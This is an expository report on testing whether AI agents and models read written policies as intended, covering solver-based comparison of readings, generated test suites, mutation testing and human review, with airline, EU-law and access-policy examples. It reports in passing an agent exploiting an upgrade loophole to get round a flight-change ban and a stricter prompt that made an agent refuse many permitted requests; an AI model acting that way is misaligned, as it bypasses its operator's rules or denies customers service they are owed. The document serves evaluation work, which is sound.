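Suppose a customer asks for a later flight between the same two cities. Reading A forbids flight changes if the customer bought the ticket as basic economy, and reading B forbids them if the ticket is basic economy now. Neither reading depends on a third fact, whether the customer has travel insurance. With three yes-or-no facts, this request can arise in 2³ = 8 situations.

| Bought as basic economy | Basic economy now | Insured | Reading A | Reading B |
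|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | forbid | forbid |
| yes | yes | no | forbid | forbid |
| yes | no | yes | forbid | **permit** |
| yes | no | no | forbid | **permit** |
| no | yes | yes | permit | **forbid** |
| no | yes | no | permit | **forbid** |
| no | no | yes | permit | permit |
| no | no | no | permit | permit |

The readings disagree on four of the eight situations. Insurance makes no difference, so these four reduce to two minimal patterns:

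- bought as basic economy, but in a higher class now
- bought in a higher class, but basic economy now

The first pattern is the upgrade route. The second is easy to overlook, but it can happen because the airline's policy in τ²-bench lets customers who move to a cheaper cabin get the difference refunded. This customer's request is allowed under reading A but refused under reading B, which otherwise looks more generous.

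A manager can judge a story more easily than a pattern. For the first pattern, the story might be: "Dana bought a basic economy ticket in March and paid in April to move to economy on the same flight. Dana now wants to fly two days later. May the agent change the flight?" Reading B is wrong if the manager says no, and reading A is wrong if the manager says yes.

A second story, about a customer who moved down to basic economy, can show that both are wrong.

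| Manager's verdict on the upgraded ticket | Manager's verdict on the downgraded ticket | Rule that fits both answers |
|---|---|---|
| forbid | permit | Reading A |
| permit | forbid | Reading B |
| forbid | forbid | No changes if the ticket was basic economy at purchase or is now |
| permit | permit | No changes only if the ticket was basic economy at purchase and still is |

Dana's story leaves out the reason for the upgrade. Neither reading depends on it, so comparing A with B will never produce two stories that differ only in the reason. If the manager replies that the answer depends on the reason, the formulas need a variable for it.

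The same two readings come up elsewhere in the policy. Customers may cancel "a business flight", which could mean a flight booked in business class or one that is in business class after an upgrade. Cao lists this as an open point and treats it as untested by the benchmark's current tasks, so a manager who had settled Dana's case would still have to settle this one.

### Computing the cases

A table works for three facts, but one for 30 facts would need more than a billion rows. A program can instead use a SAT solver, which finds a combination of true and false values that makes a formula true, or proves that none exists. The method has seven steps.

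1. Write each reading as a Boolean function, which takes yes-or-no facts and returns a yes-or-no verdict. Here A = bought and B = now.
2. Combine the two with an exclusive-or, written A ⊕ B, which is true exactly when the verdicts differ.
3. Have the solver find any situation that makes A ⊕ B true. It might return an insured customer who bought basic economy and has economy now.
4. Remove facts one at a time, as long as the readings still disagree whatever the removed facts turn out to be. Insurance can go. The current class has to stay, because if the ticket were still basic economy, both readings would forbid the change. The original class has to stay for a similar reason. Logicians call the resulting pattern a prime implicant.
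5. Exclude that pattern and search again. When the solver finds nothing more, the list covers every disagreement.
6. Select a few representative patterns, because the full list may be very long.
7. Have a language model turn each selected pattern into a story.

If the first search finds nothing, the solver has proved that the readings agree on every combination of the facts in the formulas, an assurance that a person can't get by comparing two texts side by side.

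### Nine translations of EU law

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, applied this method to ten provisions of EU law, on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts and state aid. They chose provisions with nested conditions and a single yes-or-no consequence, such as whether a practice is prohibited. Nine language models from nine companies each translated every provision into a tree. Each tree has the legal consequence at its root and the conditions below it, connected by "and", "or" and their negations. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the ten provisions gave 360 pairs of translations to compare.

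The models had each chosen their own concepts, so the trees had no common vocabulary. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the problem with an invented rule under which an organisation must delete personal data if

- (a) the retention period has expired;
- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The rule doesn't say whether (a) and (b) are alternatives. One translation treats either condition as enough, while the other requires both and also splits the request by the channels a person can use to make it. The first translation has no channels, so the comparison treats the request as a single fact. The translations then disagree whenever exactly one condition holds. In one of the resulting stories, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records expired last month, but the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

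A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the concepts across the trees. Vernie and Grabmair chose it because it was the only one of three candidates to give consistent matches on all three provisions they tried. They point out that a consistent matcher can still be wrong, and they found that it had kept apart some concepts they would have matched.

When two trees have little in common, a comparison can find few disagreements between them. Vernie and Grabmair therefore calculated coverage, the share of the two trees that the comparison covers, from 0 to 1. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97% came out as equivalent, but this is almost no evidence that the models agreed. They kept the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4, and about half of these were equivalent.

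Translations that shared more of their structure did not agree more often. Among the pairs with the highest coverage, 58% disagreed on at least one case. The correlation between coverage and the number of disagreements was only 0.09, and that number ranged from one pattern to 58,283. Two trees that look alike except for an "and" in place of an "or" can differ in thousands of verdicts. An owner who compares two translations line by line and finds them similar therefore learns little about whether they give the same verdicts.

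To reduce thousands of patterns to a readable number, Vernie and Grabmair grouped them by where in the trees the disagreement starts and what form it takes. They took the shortest pattern from each group, up to 25 for each provision. This left 148 representative cases, which Claude Opus 4.6 turned into stories. They instructed it to give only facts and no legal conclusions, so that the stories wouldn't suggest an answer.

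The models split evenly on one of these stories, in which a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use people's biometric data, such as the geometry of their faces, to infer their race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

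| Verdict | Models whose translations give it | How they read the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 | Police use is exempt only if the data were also lawfully acquired |
| Not prohibited | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 | Any police use is exempt |

The ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had built its tree so that the question didn't arise. Human readers disagree about this exception too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exception, while the organisation AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. The comparison therefore found an ambiguity in the law without any information about the legal debate.

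Another story exposed a mistake in a translation. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term counts as unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually, and a supplier who claims that they did has to prove it. In the story, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer can't change the clause, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it. Under Kimi's translation, a term counted as not negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance and also lacked proof. The manager had improvised the clause, so it did not count as unfair. In the translations by Claude and GLM, either condition was enough. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version an error, because the burden of proof protects consumers and is not an additional condition they have to meet.

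The first story calls for a decision by whoever has authority over the rule, and the second for a corrected formula. Vernie and Grabmair do not report how many of the 148 cases belong to each type, and no lawyers judged the stories. The study therefore shows that the method can find important disagreements, but not how often it does. The models also saw only the text of each provision, without the definitions and guidance that a lawyer would consult. Gemini disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs and Qwen in 32%, but the majority isn't necessarily right.

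### Comparing access policies

Computer security researchers were comparing rules by their verdicts long before language models could translate them. Access policies suit the method because they are already in a formal language. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for working out what a change to a policy does. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes a version that returns every scenario in which two policies differ, so that an administrator can see all the consequences of an edit that looks harmless. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on the tool, lists "prefer examples to proofs" among its principles.

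The comparison uses two searches, one for requests that only the first policy allows and one for requests that only the second allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) describes the four possible outcomes. The last column of the table shows how often each occurred when Vatsa and colleagues used PolicySummarizer, their tool for describing policies, to compare 546 altered cloud policies with the originals.

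| Requests only the original allows | Requests only the altered policy allows | Relation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Equivalent | 126 |
| None | Some | The altered policy is more permissive | 302 |
| Some | None | The altered policy is less permissive | 48 |
| Some | Some | Incomparable | 44 |

The other 26 comparisons ran out of time. The airline's readings A and B are incomparable because each allows a customer whom the other refuses, so a manager who wants the stricter reading can't simply pick one of them.

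Vatsa and colleagues found language models unreliable at judging which requests a policy allows. They gave models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models they tested classified 59% to 68% of the requests correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The best of them was Grok 3, from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

A computed comparison also helps people. Vatsa and colleagues showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. From the code alone, only 18 saw that the second policy added no access, and only 16 saw that it removed none. With the tool's summary of the differences, 39 and 38 got these answers right. Everyone read the code first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the two scores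 to at most about 30 and 29, more than half of the improvement. The participants all had technical backgrounds, unlike many people who write refund policies.

### Probing an agent that has only the text

Many agents receive their rules only as prose in a prompt. No formula describes how such an agent reads the rules, so a solver has nothing to compare. A tester can still look for cases where plausible readings differ and run the agent on them.

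One way to find such cases is to look for requests that models answer differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of them. To see whether such disagreement pointed to faults in a written rule, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. All five failed this check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of the requests where they had disagreed strongly. Some of these failures came from principles in the document that contradict each other.

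Other models did the checking, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the document differently. The percentages are therefore rough, but looking at where models disagree is an easy way to find clauses worth reviewing.

A single model can also supply more than one reading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a case in which a model repeatedly translated a programming task into two formal languages. Translations into the same language mostly agreed, but the two languages led to different readings of how the program should handle an empty word. Repeating the translation in only one language would not have revealed this difference. A tester can also give a language model two versions of a policy and ask for scenarios that comply with one and violate the other, as Dong and colleagues do in one of their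 prompts. Unlike a solver's answer, the model's answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

These methods suggest where readings may differ. The tester has to run the owner's agent to find out which reading it follows, and the results can be hard to interpret when the test cases differ in several ways. On one task in Cao's study, Kimi said that the ban on flight changes still applies after an upgrade. On another, in which a customer had a family emergency, Kimi said in one of four runs that an upgrade "might actually be a path forward" and tried it. The two customers differed in what they wanted, why they wanted it and how they worded the request, so nobody can tell which difference mattered, or whether the result was chance.

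Paired cases solve this problem by changing one fact at a time. The table shows four pairs for the airline's agent and what each reading predicts.

| The only difference between the two cases | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Bought as economy or as basic economy (economy now in both) | Verdict changes | Same verdict |
| Economy now or basic economy now (bought as basic economy in both) | Same verdict | Verdict changes |
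| Insured or not | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Upgraded last month or a minute ago | Same verdict | Same verdict |

The first two pairs show which reading the agent follows. The last two test whether its verdict depends on insurance or on the date of the upgrade, conditions that neither reading contains. If it does, the manager should be told.

Because an agent's verdicts vary by chance, the tester also needs to know how often they change when nothing else does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measure this by repeating identical prompts and subtracting the result:

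excess changes = changes after the edit − changes between identical runs

Suppose two identical runs of the airline's agent give different verdicts 12% of the time. If adding insurance changes the verdict 14% of the time, insurance probably has little or no effect. If moving the upgrade from last month to a minute ago changes it 60% of the time, the agent is clearly responding to the date or to what the date suggests about the customer's purpose.

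Weng and colleagues used the formula to study a different kind of edit. They kept the case the same and reworded the policy. They tested four small language models as judges, which read a record of an agent's actions and decide whether they were safe. When the new wording had the same meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the normal variation. For three of the four models, moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect. Making a strict policy lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the verdicts did depend on the policy. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes when the meaning stayed the same. The risk may therefore be smaller with stronger models, but a tester who edits a rule between two runs still should not assume that rewording it is harmless.

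Writing pairs by hand takes time, and *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work. Its program first holds 24 exploratory conversations with an agent and collects statements about the agent's rules from the replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class." It then writes a test for a statement and varies the test with one of 91 instructions, such as making two values equal or leaving out a required detail. For example, a customer with two business-class flights might ask to move only one to economy, which the airline forbids, or both, which it allows.

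Lin and colleagues tried the program on agents in four fields, including the benchmark's airline and shop. To check whether it could detect a changed rule, they rewrote one passage of a policy at a time so that it required different behaviour. The program's tests detected all eight changes to the airline's policy, but only four of the eight to the shop's. One of the undetected changes was to the rule that customers may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product.

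The program was weaker at testing both sides of a policy condition, meaning requests that meet it and requests that don't. It tested both sides of only 7% to 21% of the conditions it covered, depending on the field. Testing only one side can't show that the agent applies the condition, because an agent that refuses every request would pass every test that expects a refusal.

The program also infers correct behaviour from the agent's own replies, assuming that the agent usually follows its policy. This works for finding occasional mistakes. On the original agents, a human expert confirmed 12 real faults among the 15 failures of valid tests. But if an agent consistently tells customers that an upgrade lifts the ban on changes, the program will treat this as the rule, and the agent will pass. To catch a consistent misreading, the owner would have to read the collected statements, which are also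 useful to display on their own.

### Limits of the method

Comparing readings can't reveal an error that all of them share. In the gym example, Kimi and GLM disagreed about whether a clause had to meet one condition or both. But the directive also gives an example of a term that always counts as not negotiated, and both models mistook that example for the definition of "not negotiated". Adding models helps only if one of them reads the text differently.

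A person who knows the organisation can find some shared errors by inventing an awkward case. *What AI Can Tell You About Your Authorization Policies*, a blog post from 2025, describes an audit of a company's rules on who may open which documents. The auditor asked an AI model whether Carol, a manager, could read her employee Alice's letter to the human resources department complaining about her. The rules allowed this because managers may read everything their direct reports own, and Alice could not prevent it. Nobody disagreed about what the rules allowed, so comparing readings would not have produced this case. Only the company can decide whether it is a counterexample.

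The story may also fail to match the logic. Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether their 148 stories correctly expressed the underlying patterns, and they warn that a reviewer's verdict on an inaccurate story may be unrelated to the actual disagreement. Even an accurate story can contain distractions. In the one about the police system, the company also markets the system for post-mortem medical examinations, which is irrelevant to the disputed exception. As a possible safeguard, a second model could list the facts in the story without seeing the pattern, and both formulas could then be run on that list. If the formulas no longer disagree, the story has lost or changed part of the pattern.

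Finally, a verdict on one case leaves many possible rules open. Three yes-or-no facts produce eight situations, each of which can have either verdict, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the manager allows a change to Dana's insured ticket, 128 of them remain. Most are absurd, such as a ban that applies only to insured customers, and a well-chosen case separates the plausible ones. But a wrong rule can still give the right verdict on the case the owner reviews. GLM's translation gave the right verdict on Maria's contract, even though its definition of a negotiated term was wrong.

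## Building test cases from a written policy

A distinguishing case helps an owner choose between two readings that someone has already formulated. A test suite is a larger collection of cases that samples the whole rule, and each case pairs a situation with the verdict the agent should reach. The organisation keeps the suite and reruns it whenever the policy, the model or the tools change. The results also show the owner which clauses the agent applies as expected and which it doesn't.

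### Twelve cases for one rule

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, list four conditions in the airline's rule on cancelling a booking for a refund. Any one of them is enough:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has insurance and a reason for cancelling that it covers.

There is also an exception. If the customer has already flown, the agent has to transfer the request to a human.

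A tester can derive cases from this text piece by piece. A convenient first case is a customer who meets none of the conditions, such as someone whose plans have changed and who booked an uninsured economy ticket three days ago. Each of the other cases differs from this one as little as possible.

| Part of the rule | What differs from the starting case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No condition met | Nothing | Forbid |
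| 24 hours | Booked 23 hours and 59 minutes ago | Permit |
| 24 hours, at the limit | Booked exactly 24 hours ago | Owner decides |
| 24 hours, past the limit | Booked 24 hours and one minute ago | Forbid |
| Airline cancellation | The airline cancelled the flight | Permit |
| Airline cancellation, false claim | The customer says so, but the flight is running | Forbid |
| Business class | Business ticket | Permit |
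| Insurance | Insured and too ill to fly | Permit |
| Insurance, first half only | Insured | Forbid |
| Insurance, second half only | Too ill to fly | Forbid |
| Exception | Business ticket, first flight already flown | Transfer |
| Sequence of actions | Upgraded to business a minute ago in order to cancel | Owner decides |

Ten of the twelve verdicts follow from the policy's text. The other two depend on when the 24 hours end and what "a business flight" means, and Cao's audit lists both as open points. Writing test cases can therefore expose an ambiguity before anyone runs the agent.

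Test cases that should end in a refusal need particular care, because a customer who fails one condition may accidentally meet another. If the tester had booked the uninsured, ill customer in business class, the correct verdict would have been "permit". Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found a similar problem in tests that a language model wrote for access rules. The model sometimes gave the owner of a record and the person requesting it the same name, so a request meant to fail was legitimate. Their program checks for this and changes one detail to make the request fail. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a similar system, has trouble generating tests for compound and time-based conditions, both of which appear in the airline's rule.

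The twelve cases cover eight of the 64 possible combinations of facts, because several differ only in details such as the exact time of booking. The rule depends on six yes-or-no facts, counting insurance and a covered reason separately and prior travel as one, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The agent should transfer 32 of these to a human, permit 29 and forbid three.

Abichandani and colleagues' program extracts rules from a policy, keeps the five most important and lists the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of them that a request could break, from none to all five. A language model removes the impossible combinations, and the program then searches the database for customers and bookings that fit the rest. Deciding what the agent should do in each case is harder than running it on all of them.

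### Why random requests miss rare misreadings

An organisation could avoid writing cases by testing the agent on past requests chosen at random. Suppose a misreading changes the verdict in a fraction p of situations. The probability that n random requests all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent's misreading of a clause affects 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 requests has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it affects only flight-change requests from customers who have already upgraded, and these make up four in every 1,000 requests, the chance is about 67% (0.996¹⁰⁰). One test case written for the clause would reveal the misreading in either situation, if the agent misreads the clause consistently.

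Random requests are still useful for estimating how many customers a known problem affects. They may also contain situations nobody thought to test, though they mostly repeat the common cases.

### Altering the rule to check the tests

An agent may pass every test because it read the rule correctly or because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing helps distinguish between the two. The tester gives the agent a copy of the rule with one deliberate error and checks whether at least one test now fails, as Lin and colleagues did with their generated tests. The mutation score is the share of these errors that the test suite detects.

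The table applies this to the twelve cases, assuming that the agent follows the altered text.

| Altered rule | Case that now fails |
|---|---|
| The 24-hour condition is missing | Booked 23 hours and 59 minutes ago |
| 48 hours instead of 24 | Booked 24 hours and one minute ago |
| Insurance is enough, whatever the reason | Insured, but plans have changed |
| The exception for customers who have flown is missing | Business ticket, first flight already flown |
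| Insured customers always need a covered reason | None |

The last error would deprive insured business customers of a right that uninsured ones have. An agent could easily make the same mistake by giving the insurance clause too much weight. A thirteenth case, in which an insured business customer's plans change, would catch it.

In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), an AI agent writes the errors. A good error is one that a careless developer could have made and that has serious consequences. A separate test must also confirm that the error changed the behaviour of the agent being tested, as 87% of the attempted errors did. *AgentAssay* (2026) also checks the effect of harmless edits. A missing instruction should change the agent's behaviour, but a synonym or a harmless change of order should not.

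In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tried mutation testing on an agent that follows the airline's policy, with poor results. Yadav introduced seven faults, one at a time, including deleting the 24-hour cancellation clause, inverting a condition, removing the cancellation tool and telling the agent to transfer every customer to a human. The study compared two test suites. One was the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks, and the other was generated from the policy by a language model, with three cases for each of 30 requirements. A suite counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The hand-written suite detected none of the faults, and the generated suite detected only the instruction to transfer everyone.

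The generated suite couldn't have detected the deleted 24-hour clause, because none of its cases covered that clause. Averaging hid other faults. If a requirement has three cases out of 90, breaking it completely lowers the pass rate by at most 3.3 points. When Yadav removed the cancellation tool, all three hand-written tasks that needed it and had previously passed failed, but total passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because other tasks happened to go better. Yadav therefore recommends reporting results separately for each requirement, which would also suit a policy owner better than one percentage.

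Surprisingly, deleting the clause raised the agent's pass rate by 31 percentage points on the 13 hand-written tasks that involve it. According to Yadav, the experiment uncovered a misreading in the original agent, which had been applying the clause too broadly and refusing customers it should have helped. The evidence is limited to one run per task, one model with its reasoning switched off and one example of each kind of fault.

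The database checks missed the fault in Yadav's work that transferred everyone, but a model that read the conversations detected it. When the right outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes a test that looks only at the database. A test that expects a refusal therefore also needs to check what the agent told the customer.

Ordinary requests also often fail to reveal missing prohibitions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 altered versions of ten programs in which several agents share the work. They ran each test three times on every version and used the majority result, because agents' behavior varies between runs. Three ordinary test suites, including a random one, detected only 19% to 28% of the removed restrictions. A customer's normal request succeeds with or without the restriction, so a test has to attempt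 the forbidden action. These restrictions were part of the programs' configuration, so the study measured how well the suites detect changes, not how agents interpret written rules.

A tester can also test a description of a rule by altering the correct answers and checking whether the description excludes the altered ones. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from programming. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Similarly, an agent that refuses every refund complies with the restatement "only customers who meet a condition get a refund".

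### Where the expected verdict comes from

A test case with the wrong expected verdict can fail an agent that read the policy correctly or pass one that misread it. Only the policy owner can settle what the verdict should be, but asking the owner about hundreds of cases takes a lot of time. Most systems therefore have a language model write both the situation and the expected verdict, and that model may misread the policy in the same way as the agent.

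Even without a shared misreading, the answers can be unreliable. Abichandani and colleagues had people check ten airline conversations that their automatic evaluation had marked as successful, and only six were correct. The other four involved errors in the expected answers, missing details in the tasks or mistakes by the model that judged the conversations.

One precaution is to have a different model write the tests. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reparo*, on code that controls access to software rather than on agents. For each of 228 public software projects, one model wrote an access policy from the program's code, comments and documentation. A model from another company used the same evidence to write requests, each with an expected answer of "allow" or "deny". Where possible, it wrote these requests in pairs that differed in a single condition.

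Two people reviewed 390 of these tests and found 91.5% to 96.9% correct, depending on the policy language. If each verdict in a suite of twelve tests is right 93% of the time, independently of the others, there is still a 58% chance that at least one is wrong. The tests from any one model exercised only 51% to 78% of the policy's rules, relations or lines of code. Combining the tests from two models raised this to between 71% and 83%.

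When a test and the policy disagreed, the system first rechecked the test. In a bookshop project, one test expected the program to stop a publisher called Dante from seeing another publisher's book. The policy allowed Dante to see it, and a comment in the code showed that Dante had special permission. The disagreement led to the right answer because one of the two models had found the comment. Mostofa and colleagues warn that agreement is weaker evidence, since both models work from the same material and can make the same error.

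### Reviewing a list of behaviours instead of every case

ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft released in June 2026, asks the policy expert to check an intermediate step. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the process:

1. A language model turns the written policy into a detailed list of permitted and forbidden behaviours.
2. Developers and policy experts review and edit the list.
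3. The tool generates single requests and longer conversations, varied along dimensions that the developer chooses, such as the type of customer or the tools available.
4. It runs the agent and records every tool call as well as the final reply.
5. A language model judges each record and cites the behaviour on the list that supports its verdict.

Amazon's generated scenarios and ASSERT both show the owner material derived from a policy, but the scenarios test a formula, while ASSERT tests the agent. Reviewing ASSERT's list of behaviours saves the owner time because one line can govern many cases. An error in one line can therefore make many expected verdicts wrong, and a behaviour missing from the list will probably have no tests. Because the list restates the policy, it can also leave the upgrade route open.

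In Microsoft's own validation, the judging models typically agreed with human reviewers 80% to 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another about 90% of the time. Microsoft cautions that the models can be unreliable on subtle or specialised distinctions. ASSERT's *Concepts* page adds that results may differ between runs and that the tool doesn't replace human review.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank support. The rule required the agent to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of certain sensitive customers. The bank's software enforced this correctly for deposit accounts, but loans, brokerage accounts and client records had been added later, and nobody had connected them to the check. ASSERT generated test cases for all four areas, which revealed the missing checks.

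Authorisation requires the agent to verify before it reads the data. A final reply with the right account balance looks the same in either order, so the judge needs the record of tool calls. The developers then used the same 72 cases to compare fixes. The reported violation rate was 8% for the original agent, 6% with a stricter prompt and 0% with a rule in program code that covered every area.

A second experiment, on customers who falsely claimed authority, shows why a test suite also needs requests that the agent should grant. Across 120 new cases, a stricter prompt eliminated the forbidden behaviour. But the share of permitted requests that the agent mishandled, for example by refusing them, rose from 27% to 47%. All these figures come from invented cases and a demonstration agent, so they don't show how often such failures occur in real banks.

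### Reading the answers from an existing program

Expected verdicts are easier to determine when a program already implements the rule. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) checks written descriptions of old business software against the code. A language model reads the code and writes questions, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, along with reference answers. A second model call answers each question from the description alone. If the answers differ, the description is wrong or incomplete, and a model proposes an edit.

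An expert checked 120 of the reference answers against the code and found 119 correct. The automatic verdicts from comparing answers were less reliable. The expert agreed with 93 of 120 for the original descriptions and 109 of 120 for the revised ones. Five of the 30 edits that the expert checked introduced false claims.

These results come from code, and the reference answers may not be as accurate for a refund policy. Erata and colleagues treat the program as the standard and test whether the text describes it. A policy owner needs to test the agent against the text, because the agent's behaviour is in doubt. An organisation replacing an older refund system could use the old program to generate expected verdicts, but it would inherit any mistakes in that program.

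### Asking the owner about a few chosen cases

Attention limits how many cases an owner can judge. Yadav's generator found 30 requirements in the airline's policy, so twelve cases for each would make 360. Mostofa and colleagues' reviewers needed 30 to 60 seconds per test. At that rate, the owner would need three to six hours of sustained attention to judge the cases for a policy of about two pages.

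TiCoder, a system for writing code with AI, chooses which tests are worth a person's time. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, have a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. The system runs every test on every candidate and gives each test a score:

score = smaller group / larger group

A test scores 1 if half the candidates pass it and half fail, and 0 if they all pass or all fail. The system asks the person about the highest-scoring test, discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats.

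The same method could work for readings of a policy. The table uses the three readings of the airline's ban on flight changes: the ban depends on the current class, it depends on the class originally bought, or there is no way around it.

| Request to change the flight | Readings that permit it | Readings that forbid it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy ticket | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ticket upgraded last month for legroom | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
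| Ticket upgraded a minute ago in order to change the flight | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the manager forbids the change for the ticket upgraded a minute ago. This eliminates the first reading. The remaining two disagree about the ticket upgraded last month, which now scores 1, so a second answer decides between them. At best, each answer halves the number of readings, so four questions can distinguish up to 16. The method can't help if the correct reading is not among the candidates.

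Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers. Each completed three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the correct program among AI-written suggestions or recognise that none was correct.

| What the programmer did first | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Nothing; saw all five suggestions | 0.40 |
| Approved or rejected two tests with answers filled in | 0.84 |
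| Supplied the answers to the same two tests | 0.64 |

Only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both kinds of test. Judging a proposed answer seems to have been easier than producing one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3.

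This doesn't show that people reliably reject wrong answers. In another task, everyone rejected both proposed answers, which were wrong, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A policy manager could similarly approve a plausible verdict on an upgraded ticket without thinking through the consequences. The participants were programmers judging short functions, whereas a manager would judge how an agent treats customers.

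If the person answers wrongly, the system discards every candidate that behaves correctly on that test. TiCoder therefore lets the person mark a test as undefined, and Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a question essential in practice. A policy owner needs the same option, because an organisation that keeps the owner's answers as a test suite would judge every later version of the agent against any guesses among them.

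## Whether non-experts can spot a flawed interpretation

The fourth premise of the argument for displays is that the policy owner recognises the misreading. Even if a display shows the case that matters, it fails if the owner approves a wrong verdict. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers tested how well people check rules for games, computer programs, databases and smart homes. People did poorly when they judged a whole rule and usually did better when they judged concrete cases, although many still made mistakes.

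### Reading a formal rule

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the common claim that people can easily interpret formal rules. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of notations for rules about what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic.

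Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a rule that limited the routes a robot could take. They had to decide whether every route the rule allowed would win the game. They could answer that the rule guaranteed a win, that no route could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing route. Each participant judged 30 rules.

A simplified, invented example shows why a flawed interpretation can be hard to spot. The rule "fetch the flag and bring it home" allows a route that passes right next to an opponent, which loses the game. Someone who pictures only a safe route will approve the rule. To reject it, they have to look for a route that obeys the rule and still loses.

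Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. But half of the rules guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about rules that guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped checking once they had found one way to win.

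The notation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English but weren't significantly more accurate with it. Experience with formal logic helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew the field well were just as confident when wrong as when right, so an organisation couldn't have used their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

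Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve on this result by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged whether ten rules for a similar game would always win or could lose. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw either three winning routes to support the answer that a rule always wins, or one losing route to show that it can lose. For one of these two groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the rule.

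| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, without checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work roughly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. Overall accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. That result isn't clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study, where participants chose from three answers. The averages exclude eight people who Hurley and colleagues judged to have given up.

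The tendency to approve did not clearly recur, since participants were about equally accurate on safe and unsafe rules. But the routes they drew suggest how wrong approvals can happen. In the group without checks, people who wrongly approved an unsafe rule were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not see how it could fail. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and ask whether the rule would stop it.

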